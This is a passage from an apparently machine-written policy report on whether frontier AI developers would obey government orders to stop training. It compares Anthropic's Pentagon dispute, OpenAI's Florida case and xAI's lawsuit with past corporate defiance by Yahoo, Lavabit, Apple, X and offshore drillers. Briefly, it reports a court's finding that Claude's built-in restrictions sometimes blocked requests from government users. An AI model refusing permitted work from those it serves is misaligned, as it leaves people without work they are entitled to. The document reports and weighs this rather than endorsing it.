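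Florida argues that OpenAI has already agreed that government restraint may be needed, writing that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". The motion quotes Paul Christiano, who said on joining OpenAI's board in September that rapid progress carried a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". It also cites an OpenAI essay and an open letter from 1,300 AI industry employees, both of which supported enforced slowdowns if necessary.

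OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied in a press statement that the company wanted to work with states on policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". This is conditional compliance, at least as a policy position. It is also a fair answer to the claim that OpenAI had endorsed the injunction, because a company can support limits on the whole industry without agreeing to be the only one limited. The quotations are still useful to Florida as evidence of danger, because OpenAI would find it awkward to tell a judge that its own board member is exaggerating.

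Shortly before Florida filed the motion, OpenAI had announced a pause in training its most capable models until it had more safeguards and "alignment improvements". So OpenAI was willing and able to stop training for a time. But it had chosen the pause and would decide for itself when the safeguards were good enough. Under the injunction an outsider would have to approve them, and OpenAI might object to that much more than to losing training time. The pause also gives OpenAI an argument against the motion, since a judge may see less need for an urgent order while that training is already paused.

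Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists the case as under deliberation, with nothing after the September 28 filing. As of early December, no ruling on the motion appears to be public. The case therefore shows how OpenAI litigates and what it tells the press, but OpenAI has not yet had to decide whether to obey an order.

### xAI's challenge to a disclosure law

California requires AI companies to disclose what their training data contains. xAI sued and asked for an injunction against the law, but the district court refused, and xAI appealed. In July, California urged the Ninth Circuit appeals court to uphold the refusal, arguing that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

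The lawsuit is an ordinary, lawful way to contest a rule. It did not excuse xAI from the law, which still applied after the district court's refusal. Suing is not evidence of whether a company is obeying in the meantime, but a company that sues and obeys is complying under protest.

xAI also had less reason to negotiate than Anthropic did in June. Lutnick could lift the restrictions on Fable 5 with a letter, and did so within three weeks. A statute has no expiry date that an official can bring forward in return for a better filter. Disclosure is also permanent: a company that publishes details of its training data can't take them back if it later wins, whereas a delayed model can still go on sale. A developer ordered to stop training would be somewhere in between, since it could resume the run later but not recover the time.

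### Why OpenAI gave way to one government and fought another

Legal force explains these responses less well than how soon each company expected to get what it wanted by cooperating. OpenAI accepted a federal request that it was free to refuse, but contested a state lawsuit that could end in a binding order. It expected to be selling GPT-5.6 within weeks of accepting the federal request. Florida's lawsuit offered no such prospect, and its demands would bind only OpenAI.

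Another possibility is that developers fear Washington more than they fear the states. Federal officials can use export controls, and a developer will need their goodwill for its next model. There are too few cases to separate the two explanations. If fear of Washington matters most, a developer would probably respond to a federal order to stop training for six months by obeying and negotiating. It would be more likely to go to court if the prospect of a quick release matters most, although it could still obey during the case.

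The GPT-5.6 episode is also a mild test, because the delay was only thirteen days and, as with the Fable 5 order, the developer could keep training other models. The public record may also make developers look more compliant than they are, because a company that quietly refused an official's request would have little reason to announce it. Anthropic's refusal to give the military unconditional use of its models did become public, and the company held out even though the government was also a customer.

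## Pressure without a court order: contracts, export licences and clearances

A government without the power to order a halt can still penalise a developer for refusing to stop, by cancelling its contracts or withholding permissions it needs. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, put this kind of pressure on Anthropic in February 2026 after the company refused to drop two limits on military use of its Claude models. Anthropic lost defence business and has spent most of the year in court. As of early December, it does not appear to have accepted the Pentagon's terms.

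### What officials can withhold

| What officials withhold | Who decides | How fast it hurts | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government's own purchases | Each agency, or the president for all of them | Hours to months | Contract claims, or a suit over a legal or constitutional violation |
| Business from government contractors | The defense secretary or another agency head | At once, if the official invokes urgency | A federal court, usually afterwards |
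| Chip and technology export licences | The Commerce Department | At once for a new requirement, weeks or months for an application | Very little |
| Facility clearance | The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | Quickly, for classified work | Mostly inside the department |
| Personnel clearances | The agency responsible for the person's clearance | At once, if the agency suspends them | Internal appeal; courts rarely consider the merits |
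| Visas for foreign staff | The State and Homeland Security departments | Months for new hires, sooner if officials revoke a visa | Some for an employer's petition, almost none for a consular officer's refusal |

A developer needs a facility clearance to take on classified projects, and its staff need personnel clearances to see classified material. Anthropic got its Top Secret facility clearance only after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A company that lost its clearance therefore could not expect to replace it soon. Judges have mostly refused to second-guess clearance decisions since the Supreme Court decided Department of the Navy v. Egan in 1988.

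Judges are more willing to step in when the motive looks like retaliation. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its case against the Pentagon, cites a 2025 ruling for the law firm Jenner & Block. In that case, a federal judge struck down a presidential order that suspended the firm's clearances and put its clients' government contracts at risk. Several other large law firms had made deals with the administration instead of suing, so this kind of pressure works on some businesses. But most commercial AI training needs no clearance, so a developer could lose all its clearances without interrupting a training run.

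Refusing an American developer export licences for chips would obstruct its data centres abroad but not those in the United States, where it doesn't need an export licence to use chips. A technology licence requirement could do more damage at home, because it can shut out foreign engineers, as the June "is informed" letter did. Refusing visas would be slower, making hiring harder long before it disrupted a training run already under way, unless officials also targeted the visas of existing staff.

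The U.S. government has used contracts to pressure a frontier developer to give in, but there appears to be no public case of it using clearances or visas this way.

### The terms Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed many uses that were forbidden to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and attack it without a human decision.

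In autumn 2025, during talks about a new deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued in emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and Anthropic believed that existing surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

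The two limits were only contract terms. Anthropic could not technically enforce them on the military's systems or see how the Pentagon used the model, so officials could probably have broken them without the company finding out. The dispute was largely over who set the rules. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

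### The threats and the blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, he said, the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, its affiliates or any other agency. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

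The second threat was close to the reverse of a halt order, since Hegseth wanted to use the statute to make a company produce. It was also hard to reconcile with the first, because it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the designation implied that it was a danger. If Hegseth had carried out the second threat, Anthropic would have been legally bound to supply the model. He never did, so it is unknown whether the company would have obeyed.

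Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide that kind of access. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted an instruction to every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic.

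Agencies acted within hours. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything with the company. The National Nuclear Security Administration later issued stop-work orders.

A company has less reason to give in to government pressure if it knows the government still wants its product. Hegseth signed the formal designations on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and said they were "very close". In April, the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos.

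### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes that use similar names for the danger but define it differently. Section 3252 of Title 10 lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems because an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. Section 4713 of Title 41 is broader, referring to "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology. Both require the official to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

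Challenges under the statutes also go to different courts. A company has 60 days to contest a section 4713 action, and only in the federal appeals court in Washington (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, D.C. Circuit, 2026). Anthropic therefore filed two suits on March 9, one in that court and one in the district court in San Francisco, where it challenged the section 3252 designation and the two social media directives.

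On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction against all three measures, but she left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude through ordinary procurement. The government appealed on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency stay of her order.

The Washington court refused on April 8 to suspend the other designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. The judges weighed "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted by MeriTalk, against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war. Anthropic was now excluded from defence contracts but could still work with other agencies. At the argument on May 19, Judge Karen Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, while her two colleagues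 worried about how unpredictable the model was.

Lin gave summary judgment to Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. By then the government had dropped its most alarming argument, Michael's warning in March that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic had produced evidence that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once it is running on military systems, and the government did not contest it. The remaining complaint specific to Anthropic was that officials no longer trusted it. The same evidence implies that Anthropic could not fully comply with an order to stop all use of a model, because it could not switch off the Pentagon's copies.

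Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public, and had violated due process by giving it no proper notice or chance to respond. She also found that the designation did not fit section 3252, because a supplier that openly insists on contract terms is not a saboteur. The Pentagon had also skipped steps in its own rules, which call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The assessment came instead from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief on the government's side in Washington, objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*).

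On September 25, the Washington court ruled the other way on section 4713, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Lin had considered similar incidents and given them little weight. In the one she described in detail, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a question about the overseas operation, and Amodei then confirmed that the company had no objection.

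The difference between "adversary" and "any person" may explain part of the split, but the courts also disagreed about motive. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces a passage in which Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing government work, and that the trouble came only when it refused a contract term. Henderson dissented because she concluded that the statute did not authorise the action, so she did not reach the speech question. Katsas explains well why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why the Treasury had to stop too, or why Hegseth tried to cut off commercial dealings unrelated to the military. Lin's account of those measures is more convincing.

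Both disputes are unfinished. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018. In California, the government's appeal against the March injunction was on hold in August, at both sides' request, until the Washington court ruled. Axios, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, expected the government to also appeal Lin's August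 judgment.

### What Anthropic said it would lose

Anthropic told Lin that if all the measures stood, its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients would fall by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The government offered no competing estimate, but these are a litigant's forecasts. The losses Anthropic could document by then were smaller. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a rival's model for its Food and Drug Administration work. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about dealing with it, and investors raised similar concerns.

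Government lawyers replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring and its valuation had risen. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had been protecting the company since March. The case is also weaker evidence that Anthropic could endure such pressure, because the company bore the full blacklist for only four weeks. Still, when Amodei refused on February 26, he knew what Hegseth was threatening and had no court protection.

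### Rivals and trade associations

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a memo that The Information published, Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater". Hegseth had already told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. No rival developer filed a brief under its own name in the Washington case, although some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in a personal capacity.

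Trade associations sided more openly with Anthropic. TechNet, the Software & Information Industry Association, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Information Technology Industry Council filed a joint brief supporting it in Washington. In California, trade groups described terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and said their members had no clear guidance on products that Claude had helped to make. They also feared that officials could treat any member the same way without findings or process. After the September ruling, CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) complained that the court had widened the range of conduct that counts as a supply-chain risk.

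Lawyers at Blank Rome, writing in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. The designation covers only work for the Pentagon, but a cautious company may find it easier to drop Claude everywhere than to prove that nobody used it on a military project. A developer can therefore lose much more business than the law requires.

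### Whether this pressure could stop a training run

Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic was the measure most likely to have stopped its training. Amazon and Google supply much of the company's computing power, and both sell cloud services to the Pentagon. Anthropic disclosed in its brief that they are also the only publicly held companies with stakes of 10% or more. If both had followed the ban strictly, Anthropic could have lost most of the machines it trains on. But neither appears to have stopped supplying it, and the government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised the ban.

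The threat still has some force. As Lin observed, the Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its contractors and could quietly pass over companies that kept dealing with Anthropic. A cloud provider with billions of dollars in military work might drop Anthropic to protect that work. But it would also have to consider losing a very large customer and, for Amazon and Google, damaging their own investments in Anthropic.

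Without the contractors' help, the government's main threat would be to stop buying from a developer, and losing those sales probably would not be enough to make the developer halt. An agreement worth at most $200 million over two years is small compared with what a developer could hope to earn from its next frontier model. The threat would not affect a developer with no federal business.

The law on retaliation would probably restrain officials less in a dispute over training than it did here. Under Katsas's reasoning, refusing a term that the government considers essential is not protected speech, and a developer that simply kept training would be in much the same position. Officials would be wise to say little about the company's politics, since Hegseth's and Trump's posts gave Lin much of her evidence. They would have more trouble with the definition of a supply-chain risk. Training a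 new model doesn't make the one already on the Pentagon's computers less reliable, so even the broader statute seems a poor fit.

Due process would slow officials down only if they could not show urgency. Section 4713 lets an agency head act first and give notice later when national security requires it, and Katsas accepted that the Pentagon had treated Anthropic fairly. Lin, however, demanded evidence of an emergency for the measures before her and found none. A government facing a dangerous training run might have better evidence than Hegseth did. He had given himself six months to stop using the product he was treating as dangerous. A company that wins on procedure may still not get quick relief. In August, the Washington court ruled that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, notice before labelling it a Chinese military company, but it left the label in place while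 officials reconsidered.

Anthropic's conduct suggests that it responds more to legal force than to lost sales. It held out against the Pentagon in February, yet took Fable 5 offline within five hours in June, when keeping the model online could have been a crime. But the two demands differed. Anthropic told the Pentagon that dropping its limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders started the company, whereas it had already said that government should be able to block dangerous models. It might therefore resist pressure to pause training less than it resisted the Pentagon's demands over weapons and surveillance.

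Replacing Anthropic was easy for the Pentagon because OpenAI was ready to sign. If officials tried to use contracts to stop all frontier training, they would have to turn away every developer that kept training. Developers would know that unless most of them stopped, the military would lose access to the best new models.

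## Technology companies that resisted state orders

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have defied a binding government order in 2026, but other technology companies did in earlier disputes. Yahoo, the email service Lavabit and the social network X each refused an order, then complied once a court had punished them or was about to. Apple refused to help the FBI unlock a phone in 2016 and never had to comply, because the government found another way to open it.

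### Yahoo's secret refusal

In August 2007, Congress passed the Protect America Act, which let the government monitor, without individual warrants, people it reasonably believed to be abroad. Officials could issue "directives" requiring communications companies to help. In *Declaration of Matthew G. Olsen*, a sworn Justice Department chronology, Olsen (2014) recalled that government lawyers met with Yahoo before sending it any directives and left expecting it to refuse unless a court ordered it to comply.

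The directives arrived on November 8, and Yahoo's lawyer refused in writing the same day. He argued that the law might violate the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and objected that Yahoo had to obey at once even though a court might not review the government's procedures for months. The law protected companies from lawsuits over their help, but he worried that this protection might lapse in February 2008, while a directive could last a year. A court order would give Yahoo separate immunity, so the company had a reason to want one even if it expected to lose. An AI developer might also want a court order, because its executives could more easily justify stopping a training run to investors if a court had ordered it than if an official had asked.

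The government took Yahoo to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears surveillance cases in secret. Five months later, on April 25, 2008, the court ordered Yahoo to comply "forthwith". According to *Highlights from the Newly Declassified FISCR Documents* (2014), by ZwillGen, the law firm that represented Yahoo, the company's lawyers first saw the decision on April 29, could not take notes, and received a copy only on May 5. That day the government demanded to know whether Yahoo would obey. Yahoo replied on May 6 that it would not start complying until the court had ruled on its request for a stay.

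Asking for a stay does not suspend an order, so by then Yahoo was disobeying a court. The US Department of Justice's *Government's Motion for an Order of Civil Contempt* (2014), written that week and declassified six years later, asked for a fine if the court denied the stay and Yahoo refused to comply for another 24 hours. The fine would start at no less than $250,000 a day and double every week. At that minimum, Yahoo would owe about $26 million after four weeks and $446 million after eight. By the end of the twelfth week, the total would have matched Yahoo's 2008 revenue of $7.2 billion, as the NZ Herald pointed out.

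A fixed daily fine grows much more slowly. The FRONTIER Act's maximum of $10 million a day for a single continuing violation would total $840 million over the same twelve weeks. A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars might accept that as a cost of finishing a training run, but it could not budget for a fine that kept doubling.

Yahoo never paid a fine. The court denied the stay on May 9, and Yahoo told the judge in a compliance report (Yahoo, 2014) that it had begun complying on May 12, the day its lawyer received the denial. It continued to comply while it appealed, and lost the appeal in August. Yahoo had refused to comply for six months before any court ruled and for another 17 days after the first ruling.

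### Lavabit's unreadable keys

Lavabit was much smaller, with one owner, Ladar Levison, and about 400,000 users. On June 28, 2013, the FBI got an order to install a device on its system that would record the metadata of one user's email, such as who was writing to whom and when. A redaction error in the court file later revealed that the user was Edward Snowden. Levison told agents on the day of the order that he did not intend to comply. A magistrate judge then issued a second order, warning him that he could face criminal contempt.

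Levison ignored the FBI's requests to talk for eleven days. He then offered to collect the data himself for $2,000 and hand it over at the end of the 60-day surveillance period, or when his schedule allowed. *In re Under Seal* (Agee, 2014), the appeal court's opinion, explains that the government refused because it wanted the data in real time and would have had no means of checking what he gave it. A government would probably also refuse a developer's offer to monitor its own training pause.

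In mid-July, Levison let the FBI install its device, but it was almost useless because the traffic was encrypted and he kept the keys. He kept them because Lavabit used the same few keys for all its customers, so anyone who had them could read everyone's traffic, although the order covered only one account. On August 1, a judge told him to hand over the keys by 5 p.m. the next day. Just before the deadline, he gave the FBI an 11-page printout of the keys in 4-point type, most of it illegible.

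The printout was closer to evasion than to protest, since Levison claimed to obey while supplying the keys in a form the FBI could not use. On August 5, the judge imposed a fine of $5,000 a day until Lavabit produced the keys electronically. Levison did so two days later and, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Lavabit*, shut the service down the same day. He wrote on its website that he would not "become complicit in crimes against the American people".

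Closing Lavabit protected its users from future surveillance using the encryption keys it had surrendered. Lavabit's delay in complying had also partly worked, because the FBI permanently lost six weeks of data about its target.

Levison lost his appeal in April 2014. The court did not rule on his main argument, that the surveillance statute did not entitle the government to the keys, because he had never made it to the trial judge. He had said only that giving up the keys would compromise his whole network, and his side had conceded that the government was entitled to the information it wanted. He had no lawyer for part of the case, but Judge Agee did not accept that as an excuse. A frontier developer would have good lawyers from the start and would be unlikely to make this mistake.

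### Apple and the San Bernardino phone

In December 2015, a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the FBI had a warrant to search an iPhone that one of them had used for work, but the phone was locked and had a feature that erased its data after ten wrong passcodes. On February 16, 2016, prosecutors asked Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym to order Apple to help, and she did so that day without first hearing from the company. The order required Apple to write a version of the phone's software that disabled the erase feature and let the FBI try passcodes rapidly by computer.

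The US Department of Justice's *Government's Ex Parte Application for Order Compelling Apple Inc. to Assist Agents* (2016) relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 statute that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their jurisdiction. In 1977, the Supreme Court relied on the act to uphold an order making a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. Prosecutors thought Apple was in much the same position. Apple answered that the telephone company had only lent equipment and staff it already had, whereas Apple's engineers would have to create something new that they considered dangerous.

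Apple also argued that Congress had considered making companies break their own encryption but had never required it. In its motion, quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Files Official Motion to Vacate Court Order* (2016), Apple denied that the All Writs Act let the government "conscript and commandeer" a company. It also made a First Amendment claim, since courts have treated computer code as speech and Apple did not want to write this code. Its most practical objection was about precedent, as it predicted that another prosecutor would want the same help in another case within days, according to the ABA Journal's *Apple moves to vacate court order*.

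Apple contested Pym's order without defying it. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, publicly rejected the order within hours, but the order gave the company a few days to object, and the court extended the deadline. Apple filed its motion on February 25, as Mealey's (2016) reported, and Pym had not ruled on it when the case ended. Apple's conduct is therefore evidence that a large company will use an opportunity to object, but weak evidence about whether such a company would disobey.

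In a similar case in New York, Magistrate Judge James Orenstein refused on February 29 to make Apple extract data from an iPhone that investigators had seized in a drug case. He held that prosecutors could not use the All Writs Act to get a power that Congress had chosen not to give them. His ruling did not bind Pym, but it gave the government good reason to worry about losing in California.

The day before a hearing set for March 22, the government asked for a delay because an outside party had offered a way into the phone. On March 28, it told Pym that it had the data and no longer needed Apple. It dropped the New York case in April after someone supplied the passcode. No appeals court decided whether the government was entitled to Apple's help, and it is unknown whether Apple would have written the software after a final defeat. Another judge later held Apple in contempt for disobeying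 an order about its App Store rules, so the company has not always complied after losing.

### X and Starlink in Brazil

X went further than the American companies. Justice Alexandre de Moraes of Brazil's Supreme Court had ordered it to block accounts that he was investigating for spreading disinformation and attacking the court. X's owner, Elon Musk, called this censorship and announced in April 2024 that the platform would stop obeying such orders. The company also argued that the orders violated Brazil's constitution and the country's main internet law.

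On August 17, X announced that it was closing its Brazilian office, although Brazilians could still use the platform. It said Moraes had threatened to arrest its legal representative. In his written vote on the case, Moraes (2024) called the closure a fraudulent way to keep disobeying, and noted that X announced it a day after a panel of the court unanimously rejected X's appeal in an identical dispute. Brazilian law requires a foreign company to have a local representative who can receive court orders. Moraes gave X 24 hours to name one, but X did not do so.

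On August 30, he suspended X throughout the country until it obeyed all the outstanding orders, paid its fines and named a representative (Supremo Tribunal Federal, 2024). Anyone who used a virtual private network to get around the block risked a fine of R$50,000 a day, about $9,000.

Moraes had already frozen the Brazilian bank accounts, property and vehicles of Starlink, the satellite internet provider owned by Musk's rocket company SpaceX, because X had not paid its fines. He also told the central bank to stop Starlink from moving money abroad. Starlink informally told Brazil's telecoms regulator that it would not block X for its customers. *Elon Musk backs down in fight with Brazil* (Carvalho, 2024) reports that Starlink reversed that decision within a week of the freeze, while still calling the freeze illegal. In September, banks transferred R$18.35 million from X's and Starlink's frozen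 accounts to the government, and Congresso em Foco's *Rede social X foi suspensa pelo ministro Alexandre de Moraes* put Starlink's share at R$11.07 million. American courts normally treat related companies as separate debtors, so a US judge would need strong grounds to freeze or take a sister company's assets over an AI developer's unpaid fines.

Despite the block, X briefly became available again to many Brazilians in mid-September after it changed network providers. X called this inadvertent, but the court fined it for breaching the suspension (JURIST, *Brazil Supreme Court fines X over noncompliance with suspension order*, 2024). It is hard to tell from the public record whether X was trying to evade the block.

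By then, X was close to giving in. On September 20, it reappointed the representative who had resigned in August and told the court that it had blocked nine accounts under investigation, according to JURIST's *X must pay fines to resume activities in Brazil* (2024). It then paid R$28.6 million (about $5 million) in fines into the wrong government account. The court kept X blocked until the money reached the right account, and Moraes lifted the block on October 8.

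Carvalho had written in early September that Musk seemed willing to accept losing Brazil. That was a reasonable reading of Musk's statements, but X reversed course within three weeks. An analyst quoted in ABC News' *Elon Musk's X is back in Brazil after its suspension* attributed the reversal to money, because Brazil was X's third-largest market and the company needed its advertisers more than they needed X. An AI executive's public defiance might be an equally poor guide to what the company would do after a month of losses.

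### How long resistance lasted

| Company | Order | First response | Days to resolution | Sanction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo, 2007–08 | Help with surveillance of users abroad | Refused without a court order | 186 from the directives, 17 from the court order | Threatened fine of $250,000 a day, doubling weekly | Complied, then lost its appeal |
| Lavabit, 2013 | Help monitor one user, later surrender encryption keys | Refused, then stalled | 40 | $5,000 a day, for two days | Gave up the keys, closed, lost its appeal |
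| Apple, 2016 | Write software to help unlock a phone | Objected in court | 41 | None | Government withdrew |
| X, 2024 | Block accounts, name a representative | Refused and closed its office | 39 from the nationwide block | Fines, the block and a freeze on Starlink's assets | Met every demand |

Three of these disputes lasted about forty days, counting from the first court order or, for X, from the block. The similarity is probably a coincidence, but a developer that resisted for as long as Levison did would use up most of the FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional order. If its training run was nearly finished, it could complete the model before giving in. The government could then forbid it to use or release the model, but the weights would already exist.

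Yahoo and Lavabit both held out while they still had some hope of persuading a judge, and complied within days of losing it. Yahoo stopped resisting as soon as it lost its request for a stay, before any fine began. Levison gave in to a fine of $5,000 a day, having already lost his motion to cancel the warrant. X's fines were small for a company owned by one of the richest people in the world, but it was also losing a market of at least 20 million users. The size of the fines therefore explains little about when the companies gave in. If AI developers behave the same way, how soon they comply will depend at least as much on how quickly the courts rule as on the size of the fines.

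### Companies that obey quietly

These four cases are famous because the companies resisted, so they make resistance look more common than it is. Apple had quietly helped investigators get data from locked phones for years before it fought them. Prosecutors in the New York case counted about 70 earlier orders that Apple had obeyed, and it objected in that case only after Orenstein asked for its views. Google, Meta and Apple report that they hand over at least some user data in response to most requests from American authorities. Routine requests cost a company little, so the high rate of compliance is weaker evidence of how it would respond to an order that would cost it billions.

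Secrecy hides both compliance with state orders and resistance to them. The Intercept (2014), citing the Washington Post, reported that other companies also received directives under the 2007 law and that the government used its victory over Yahoo to press others to comply. Yahoo's resistance stayed almost unknown for six years. The surveillance appeal court sealed the classified record in January 2009, and Yahoo did not ask for publication until June 2013, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo Pursuant to Section 105B*. Snowden's leaks had just begun by then. Yahoo's lawyers had been told to expect a 25-year wait before they could discuss the case.

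A government could also keep its orders to AI developers secret. The June letter to Anthropic became public largely because hundreds of millions of people could see that a product had disappeared. If officials had privately told a developer to stop an unannounced training run, and it had obeyed, outsiders might not know. Secret evasion would be just as hard to detect, so some of the unknown cases could be evasion rather than compliance.

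### Orders to help and orders to stop

The orders to these four companies also differed from a halt order because none required a company to stop its main work. Yahoo, Lavabit and Apple had to help investigators, and X had to remove accounts and appoint a representative. Yahoo could comply fully and still run its email service, and Apple could still sell phones. The companies objected mainly on principle, or because they feared for their reputation with customers. A developer ordered to stop training would have those objections and would also fall behind its rivals, so it might resist harder than these cases suggest.

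An AI developer would have less to lose than Yahoo or Apple by obeying an order while it appealed, because it could resume a paused training run if it won. Yahoo could not take back its customers' messages once the government had read them, and software that unlocks iPhones would be hard to keep secret once Apple had written it, so both companies had a strong reason to refuse until a court had ruled.

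Brazil's leverage over X would be hard to reproduce when enforcing a halt order against an AI developer. X got its business back by obeying, but a developer that obeyed a halt order would lose part of its business. The government would have to threaten something else the company valued, such as its right to sell the models it had already released.

Levison's form of protest would also not work against a halt order. He closed his company so that the government could not keep using it. Apple did something similar on a smaller scale in February 2025, when it withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British users after the UK government secretly demanded access. A developer that shut down in protest at a halt order would be doing what the government wanted and more, so it would have to keep training to resist.

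Governments depend less on a company's cooperation when they want it to stop doing something than when they want its help. Only Apple could sign software that an iPhone would accept, and only Levison had Lavabit's keys. By contrast, Brazil's internet providers blocked X without X's help, and a government might get a cloud company to cut off an AI developer's access to chips, or a utility to cut off the developer's power. It would be harder for the government to know whether it needed to do this, because a training run that continued in secret would be much less obvious than Levison's unreadable printout of his keys.

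## Businesses ordered to stop work: offshore drilling, wind farms and a car plant

American officials have several times ordered businesses to stop expensive work already under way. Offshore drilling companies in 2010 and wind farm developers in 2025 went to court, and there is no sign that any of them kept working while they waited for a ruling. In March 2020, Tesla closed its car plant in Fremont, California, a week later than ordered. Seven weeks after closing the plant, it openly defied the order by reopening it, and nobody punished the company.

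### The deepwater drilling moratorium

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and started an oil leak that lasted almost three months. On May 28, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered a six-month halt to the drilling of new wells in more than 500 feet of water. His department wrote to the operators of the 33 wells then being drilled, telling them to stop.

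Salazar relied on a safety report that seven outside engineers had supposedly reviewed. The appeals court's opinion in the case that followed, *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (Southwick, 2013), notes that five of the seven had never reviewed or agreed to a six-month ban.

Hornbeck Offshore sued on June 7 with about 40 other companies. It supplied ships to nearly all the operators that drilled wells, but did no drilling itself. Legion LegalTech was in a similar position when it sued over the Fable 5 order while Anthropic negotiated. A supplier also loses money from a halt, but may worry less than the halted company about annoying the regulator.

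Judge Martin Feldman granted a preliminary injunction on June 22, finding that the department had probably failed to justify the ban properly. Salazar announced the same day that he would issue a new one. His department told the operators of the 33 wells that the first order no longer had legal effect, but six days later an assistant secretary told a meeting of industry representatives that a second was coming. One of them took this as a warning not to spend money on restarting. On July 8 the appeals court told Salazar that he could ask again for emergency help if he showed that rigs were drilling or about to drill, which suggests that nobody had restarted by then.

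The second moratorium began on July 12. It had the same scope as the first but a longer explanation and more evidence. Salazar lifted it on October 12, a few weeks early. The companies had won in court after 25 days, but they could legally drill for only 20 days before the second moratorium began.

Feldman held the department in contempt in February 2011, writing that its conduct "showcases its defiance", as Courthouse News Service reported. He also awarded Hornbeck about $530,000 in fees and costs. The appeals court reversed him two to one. Southwick accepted that the department had meant to restore the ban from the moment Feldman blocked it, but Feldman had only barred officials from enforcing the first order, not from issuing another. Southwick added that the case would have been very different if Feldman had ruled that the department had no power to impose such a ban. Judge Jennifer Elrod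 dissented, warning that the decision might encourage creative ways around court orders.

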